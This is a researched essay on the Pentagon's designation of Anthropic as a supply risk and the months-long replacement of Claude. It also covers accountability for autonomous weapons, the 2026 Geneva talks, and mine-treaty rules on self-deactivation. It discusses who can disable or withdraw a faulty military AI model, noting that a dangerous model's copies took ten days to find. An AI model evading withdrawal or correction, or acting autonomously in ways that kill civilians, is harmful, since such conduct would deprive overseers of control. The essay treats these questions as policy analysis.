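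The unreliability of AI models explains Anthropic's refusal on weapons better than its refusal on surveillance. A model could be very good at searching millions of Americans' records, and some people would object more strongly the better it became. Anthropic's position on surveillance rests on a moral and political judgement, and the Pentagon can fairly ask why a company's judgement should prevail over the law.

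The Pentagon is right that a supplier shouldn't be able to interfere with an operation once it has begun. But it could have protected itself by ending the contract and buying from someone else. The designation went much further, because it stopped other defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business, though no court has assessed that figure (Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*). The company can survive, since it raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November. A smaller supplier might feel it had to accept whatever terms the Pentagon offered. Anthropic makes this argument in its request for a rehearing, warning that American companies risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

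A supplier's refusal is also a weak way to prevent autonomous weapons, because it limits only one model and the Pentagon can turn to a competitor. The democratic argument supports a law passed by Congress more than it supports either a company's terms or a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite. So far Congress has mostly asked for information, for example by requiring the Pentagon to report waivers.

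### Almost seven months to replace Claude

The Pentagon set a deadline of 30 September 2026 to end all work with Anthropic, almost seven months after the designation. Three months in, it was still testing replacements. On 11 September, officials expected to have all classified work off Claude by October. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) called the migration fast-tracked. By contrast, Anthropic took less than five hours in June to cut off every user of Fable 5, which had been on sale for three days.

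The armed forces had used Claude on classified and sensitive systems, reportedly including during the January operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. CNBC reported that they still used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. Nobody has published how many staff relied on Claude or for which tasks, so it is hard to say how much worse they would have worked without it. Contractors made the withdrawal harder because they had to find out where they used Claude indirectly, for example through another company's software.

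The long phase-out is hard to reconcile with the official reason for the designation. Hegseth had found that no milder measure was reasonably available, yet the Pentagon kept using the product in a war, when a sudden refusal would have done the most harm. Perhaps officials did not think the danger was as urgent as they claimed. Or they may have believed it was, but judged that a sudden stop would be even more dangerous for the troops. In that case the Pentagon depended on the product for at least some tasks and had no adequate fallback.

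If the Pentagon did replace the model in seven months, that was still respectable. When CNBC asked Michael in November whether the department was using Claude at all, he said it was not doing so for "war activities" or for work in its supply chain. That doesn't rule out other uses. In May he had called Anthropic's Mythos "a separate national security moment" because it can find and repair software weaknesses. So officials can regard Anthropic as a risk and still want the one product they can't easily get elsewhere.

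### Military AI that its supplier can't switch off

NSPM-11 is meant to prevent a repeat. It blames earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and gave agencies 120 days to make it easier to bring in advanced models from several companies. Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy. They can grant exceptions of up to a year when national security requires them. These rules should make it easier to withdraw a faulty model, because another one would be ready.

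The memorandum also says that no company may be able to disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, prevent its use or materially change it without the government's approval. A week later, the government relied on Anthropic having that ability when it made the company withdraw Fable 5. The AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to be able to cut off any customer. Unless Congress exempted the armed forces, someone would have to decide whether the Act or the memorandum applied to them.

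There are good reasons to deny a supplier the power to shut down military AI systems in wartime. The company could make a mistake, give in to foreign pressure or be hacked. The memorandum still requires that the government itself be able to monitor and correct these systems.

But the developer is often the first to learn that a model has a dangerous fault. It could withdraw the model from its commercial customers within hours, but it would have to persuade the Pentagon to stop the military copies. OpenAI needed ten days to find the last known copy of a dangerous model inside its own company. On a classified network, a developer's engineers could not start looking until the Pentagon let them in.

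## Who answers for an autonomous weapon, and the United Nations talks

Directive 3000.09 names the officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before American forces can use it, but it doesn't settle who should be held responsible if the weapon kills the wrong people. Philosophers and lawyers have debated this for about twenty years. Diplomats have been discussing rules for these weapons in Geneva since 2014, and in November 2026 they agreed to continue for two more years.

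### A mistaken strike

Suppose an army sends a drone to search a valley for military lorries. The enemy is jamming the radio link, so nobody can call the drone back. It finds a lorry full of grain, mistakes it for a military one and destroys it, killing four civilians. The manufacturer had told the army that the software made such a mistake in about one attack in 50. The officer in command knew this, believed that almost no civilians were left in the valley and ordered the attack, and a sergeant launched the drone.

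The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly be blamed for a death caused by an autonomous weapon. He assumes that an army may kill in war only if some person can justly be held responsible for the deaths. It would be unfair to blame the programmers, because they may have warned the army about mistakes, and because a machine that learns and decides for itself will do things they couldn't predict. Armies hold officers responsible for shells that go astray, since the officers accepted that risk. But blaming an officer becomes less fair the less the officer's orders determine what the machine does. The machine can't be blamed either, because it makes no sense to punish something that can't suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control fully but are not responsible enough to blame.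 He concludes that using autonomous weapons would be unethical.

Philosophers call this the responsibility gap, the claim that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some harms done by autonomous systems. Sparrow had in mind much more sophisticated machines than the drones now flying in Ukraine. In his main example, an aircraft controlled by AI deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered, for reasons of its own. The drone in the valley was closer to an inaccurate shell, because it had no reasons and simply misread a picture, and the officer knew how often it made such mistakes. Even by Sparrow's standards, the officer seems a fair person to blame if the attack was careless. It is harder to hold anyone responsible if the drone failed in a way nobody had foreseen, for instance because snow on the lorry's roof made it look like a military one and nobody had tested the software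 in snow.

### Commanders, states and payment without fault

The doctrine of command responsibility fits the grain lorry case badly, though lawyers often cite it to argue that commanders already answer for what their forces do. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a commander is guilty if troops under his effective control commit crimes that he knew or should have known about, and he failed to prevent or punish them. A drone can't intend anything, so it can't commit a crime for the commander to prevent or punish.

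Prosecutors could instead charge the officer himself with attacking civilians. They would have to prove that he meant to or, before some courts, that he was reckless. They might succeed if he had sent the same drone into a crowded market, but would probably fail if he had sent it into a valley he honestly believed to be empty. An officer who kept ordering such attacks after learning that they had burned three or four lorries full of civilians would find it much harder to plead an honest mistake.

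A state can be held responsible even if no guilty individual is found. Since 1907 the law of war has made a state responsible for everything its armed forces do and liable to pay compensation when they break the rules. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work* describes an earlier chair's summary of the Geneva talks, which similarly places legal obligations on states and people, "not machines". This closes part of Sparrow's gap, because the state whose army sent the drone can't avoid responsibility by blaming the software.

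But a state owes compensation only if the attack was unlawful, and a reasonable mistake usually isn't. Armies must take feasible precautions, but these don't prevent every error. The lorry driver's family would also struggle to bring a claim, because courts generally won't hear cases about another country's military operations. After the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, it was Iran that took the United States to the International Court of Justice. In 1996 the American government agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting legal liability.

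In *War Torts* (2016), the American law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed that states should have to pay for the harm their autonomous weapons do. A tort is a wrong for which the law demands compensation rather than punishment. She argued that these weapons may do things that look like war crimes, such as destroying a village, without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, and that criminal law can't deal with such cases. Her 2022 article of the same title extended the idea to all weapons and to civilians harmed by lawful attacks.

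Space law provides a precedent for liability without fault. A state must pay for damage that its satellites cause on the ground, even if it took every precaution. After a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid 3 million Canadian dollars.

For the grain lorry, the army would owe the families money whether or not the officer had been careless, and the amount would strongly affect how hard the army tried to prevent mistakes. Suppose an army makes 1,000 such attacks a month. If one in 50 is a mistake and each mistake kills four people, 20 wrongful strikes would kill 80 people. At $500,000 a death, the state would owe $40 million a month, or $40,000 for every attack, far more than a small drone costs. The army would then have a strong reason to improve the software or keep a person watching. At $2,500 a death, the usual ceiling on American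 condolence payments in Iraq, the cost would be only $200 an attack, and commanders would hardly notice it.

Paying compensation isn't a form of condemnation, and a rich state might treat the payments as a running cost. Somebody would also have to work out whose drone it was, which is difficult if it sent back no pictures. Still, Crootof's proposal is the best of these answers for an honest mistake, because the families wouldn't have to prove what anyone was thinking. It would work alongside criminal law, which is still needed for commanders who don't care whom their weapons hit.

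### The sergeant who launched it

In practice, blame may fall on someone who had very little control over what the system did. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it. A car's crumple zone protects the driver in the same way, by absorbing the force of a crash.

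After one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been looking away from the road, but not the company. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The Army board that recommended a reprimand for the Patriot officer in 2003 may have made the same kind of judgement.

In the valley, the sergeant risks taking the blame. He couldn't see the lorry and couldn't have stopped the drone. But investigators will find his name in the launch record, and if he skipped one item on a checklist, they can present the strike as his error. Sparrow worried that nobody would be responsible for such deaths. Elish argues that an army can avoid that embarrassment by blaming somebody junior. A rule that requires "a human" to be responsible makes this more likely unless it also requires that the person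 could have acted differently.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners have tried to express that requirement in the phrase "meaningful human control". In 2013, Article 36, a British disarmament group, began calling for such control over individual attacks, and the phrase has since become the usual name for what opponents of autonomous weapons want. In its *Statement on Box V* of March 2026, the coalition Stop Killer Robots told the Geneva talks that real accountability is possible only with such control.

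The phrase is popular partly because it is vague. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a more exact meaning, with two conditions. The system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people who designed and use it. Its actions must also be traceable to at least one person who understood what it could do and accepted responsibility for using it. The strike in the valley arguably meets the second condition, since the officer knew the error rate and gave the order. It fails the first because the lorry's cargo of grain had no effect on what the drone did.

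Most governments don't demand that a person approve every strike, but it is harder to settle how early the human decision may come. In 2025 the chair of the Geneva talks asked delegates whether people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, "for instance before the system autonomously selects and engages a target", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. If they can, the officer in the valley was in control when he chose the area and the type of target, even though nobody could intervene afterwards.

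### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons causing excessive suffering or indiscriminate harm. Separate protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and supporters of binding rules want a new one on autonomous weapons. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

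Most proposals would ban any autonomous weapon that an army can't use within the laws of war, and put limits and requirements on all the others, according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. Governments still disagree about which weapons belong in which group. In a working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) says the ban should include systems that target people directly. A ban on targeting people wouldn't cover the drone in the valley, because it was looking for vehicles, but the limits would apply to it.

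A group of government experts worked on the text for three years, meeting formally for ten days a year. The group formally adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, though the session ran into the early hours of the next day. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) criticises Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening widely supported provisions. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, records several delegations listing their own disappointments.

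| In the agreed text | Left out at the end |
|---|---|
| A description of what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon | References to the weapons' design and development |
| Control and human judgement, as a requirement for complying with the law | Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability |
| Restrictions on systems that can't comply with the laws of war | Ethical considerations |
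| Measures against bias and other risks | Human approval of significant changes to a mission or its targets |
| Human accountability, which nobody can transfer to a machine | Legal reviews of weapons that someone modifies after approval |

Before the group adopted the description, the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record that whether a weapon fits it depends on what the weapon can do, not on what its makers designed it for (United Nations transcript, 4 September). A drone doesn't fit the description if soldiers identify a particular enemy formation and send the drone against it, but it does if they give it a class of targets, such as tanks, and let it choose among them. This test is stricter than one based on design, because a manufacturer couldn't avoid the rules by advertising a drone as remotely controlled if it can also choose targets by itself.

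The section on control is weaker. An Italian diplomat said the text recognises control that people exercise "directly or indirectly". Turkey, where the Kargu-2 comes from, said the text should not be read as requiring constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. The officer's decision before the launch would probably satisfy both governments.

A late draft was more specific, listing limits on the types of target and on the area, time and number of attacks, along with the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged governments to keep these points. The delegates who complained about the cuts didn't mention deactivation, so that point may have stayed in the final report. However, the Red Cross said the report restated general principles and lacked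 the operational guidance that developers and soldiers need.

The loss of traceability matters most for accountability. If the drone in the valley kept no record of what it saw and why it attacked, investigators could not tell a software fault from a reckless order. Every theory of blame except Crootof's depends on that record, and even hers requires somebody to identify the drone. The missing rule on modified weapons also matters because drone makers in Ukraine retrain their software constantly, so a drone may fly with different software from the version a lawyer approved a few months earlier.

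### The American, Russian and Israeli reasons

Russia said at the preparatory meeting that existing law fully applies to weapons with AI, and that it had heard no convincing argument for extra bans or limits. It said the weapons had big advantages that could reduce harm in war. It accepted that human control is important but wanted each state to decide what form this takes. Such a rule would restrain no government, because each could define control as whatever its army already does.

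The United States also argues that existing laws are sufficient, according to The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*. In September its delegate stressed that the experts needed more time to work out in more detail how the existing rules apply to these weapons and when a modified system needs a new legal review. He proposed more sessions, subgroups for technical and legal questions, and voluntary exchanges in which governments describe their own practice. This work would be useful, but the experts could probably do it while negotiating a treaty.

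Israel spoke briefly and gave fewer reasons. It called the Convention the most appropriate forum, stressed that the agreed elements leave open what should follow, and said it was ready for further discussion.

These positions rest on the familiar military case for autonomy, which *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2026), from the Finnish research institute FIIA, also sets out. India instead warned against stigmatising new technology.

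Singapore, which also wants binding rules, made the best practical argument against hurrying. It said a treaty would hardly be effective without the states most able to build these weapons. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines is a fair test of this argument. More than 160 countries joined and destroyed tens of millions of mines, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out, and some European members have recently left because they fear Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers would probably also be useful in many places but weakest where a large war seems likely.

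### Two more years

The Convention's five-yearly Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026. Campaigners wanted it to agree a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would ban some systems and regulate others, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had formally proposed opening negotiations, and by September 70 of the 128 parties supported doing so. During the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 states in favour of a treaty.

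The talks ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. LB.ua, citing The Guardian, reports that Russia obstructed tougher restrictions by dragging out the talks, and that the United States did not support binding rules. It also reports that Ukraine supported a protocol or was at least open to one. That is surprising because Ukraine's army benefits so much from drones that attack without a radio link, although Russia also uses such drones against Ukraine.

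The conference instead gave the experts a new mandate for 2027 and 2028. They are to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes mixed reactions. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but accepted that people could view it positively or negatively. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had agreed only to talk for a fourteenth year "while these weapons enable atrocities".

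The Red Cross said it regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate negotiating mandate, according to Anews. Nakamitsu responded to such criticism by saying that the path to a binding agreement "is still open; it's not closed". She is right, and the experts' task is now more definite, because they must write an instrument rather than just list what one might contain. But they still work by consensus, so any government that opposed a binding treaty in 2026 can block one in 2028.

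Even if the talks succeeded, a new protocol would take time to come into force. The parties adopted the Convention's amended protocol on mines in May 1996, and it took effect in December 1998. At the same pace, one on autonomous weapons adopted in November 2028 would take effect around the middle of 2031, and only for countries that had accepted it.

The UN General Assembly could move faster because it decides by vote. In October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The Red Cross reported that 163 states voted in favour but did not say which voted against. The year before, 156 states had supported a milder text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). That text called on the experts to finish their work "with a view to future negotiations" (UN General Assembly).

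In 2023 the committee approved its first resolution on these weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Russia and India voted against it, while China, Israel and Turkey abstained, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Russia said the text was an attempt to undermine the work in Geneva.

The Assembly has rescued a stalled treaty before. In 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, the Assembly adopted it by vote within days. In den Bosch warned in March 2026 that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty on autonomous weapons if the Geneva talks failed. The new mandate makes a breakaway treaty less likely before 2028, because governments that dislike the idea can say the experts need time to finish.

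### Mines that must stop themselves

Governments have already agreed on binding rules for mines, which are crude autonomous weapons. Once a soldier has laid a mine, it explodes when anything sets it off, and nobody can call it back. TRENDS Research & Advisory, a think tank in Abu Dhabi, counts both anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines as autonomous.

Sea mines raised the problem of weapons beyond human control long before AI did. During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, mines that had broken loose or drifted away kept sinking ships, including those of neutral countries. A Hague Convention of 1907 therefore forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. It also requires anchored mines to become harmless as soon as they break free, and torpedoes to become harmless when they miss.

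The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has much more exact standards for mines on land. Under its amended mines protocol of 1996, at least 90 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each must also have a backup that makes it stop working when a vital part, such as the battery, runs out. Together, the two mechanisms must ensure that no more than one mine in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

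Anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand must meet the same standards, unless they are in a marked area with military guards and a fence or similar barrier to keep civilians out. The protocol requires such mechanisms in scattered anti-vehicle mines only "to the extent feasible".

The United States, Russia and Israel are parties to this protocol, so they have accepted, at least on paper, that a weapon nobody controls must eventually stop by itself, and that a treaty can set a failure rate for the mechanism that stops it. This doesn't fit well with the claim that general principles are enough for autonomous weapons.

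### Would the same rule work for drones?

A mine can kill a farmer years after a war, but a small attack drone usually flies for less than an hour before its battery runs out. A rule that made the drone in the valley harmless after 30 minutes would not have saved anyone, because the drone could have hit the grain lorry in its second minute.

If an army launched 10,000 drones and each attacked something, a mistake in one attack out of 50 would produce 200 wrongful strikes. If none of the drones found a target, a self-deactivation backup as reliable as a mine's would leave at most ten of them live. Self-deactivation would deal with the smaller problem, but it is still worth having because many drones come down without hitting anything, and some land beside a road and wait for a vehicle to pass. A waiting drone is very much like a mine, and there is no good reason to hold it to a lower standard.

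The treaty could also limit how often a weapon may select the wrong target. But recognition software may do much worse in battle than in tests, so compliance would be harder to check than it is for a mine's timer, which a laboratory can test under almost any conditions.

The Hague rule of 1907 is a better model because its time limit starts when a person loses control. Applied to drones, it would let a weapon continue for a short time after its link failed and then require it to disarm. If the limit were two minutes, a drone flying at 90 kilometres an hour could cover three kilometres, enough to finish an attack on a target that a pilot had already chosen but not to make a long search through a jammed valley. The main military objection to drones that turn back when they lose contact is that jamming can stop every attack. Under this rule, jamming would still stop the most dangerous attacks,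 but not all attacks.

Armies would object that the limit rules out long-range attacks despite jamming, such as Ukraine's on Russian bombers. A treaty could allow more time for targets that are military by nature and far from civilians. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a draft from before the final cuts, included limits on area and duration and mechanisms for deactivation or self-destruction. The experts could return to these provisions in 2027.

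Enforcement would be harder than with mines, because a programmer can change a time limit in software within minutes without outsiders knowing. A separate timer in the drone's fuse would be better. The guidance software couldn't override it, and specialists who take apart captured drones, as Ukrainians did with the V2U, could check whether it was there and how long it was set for.
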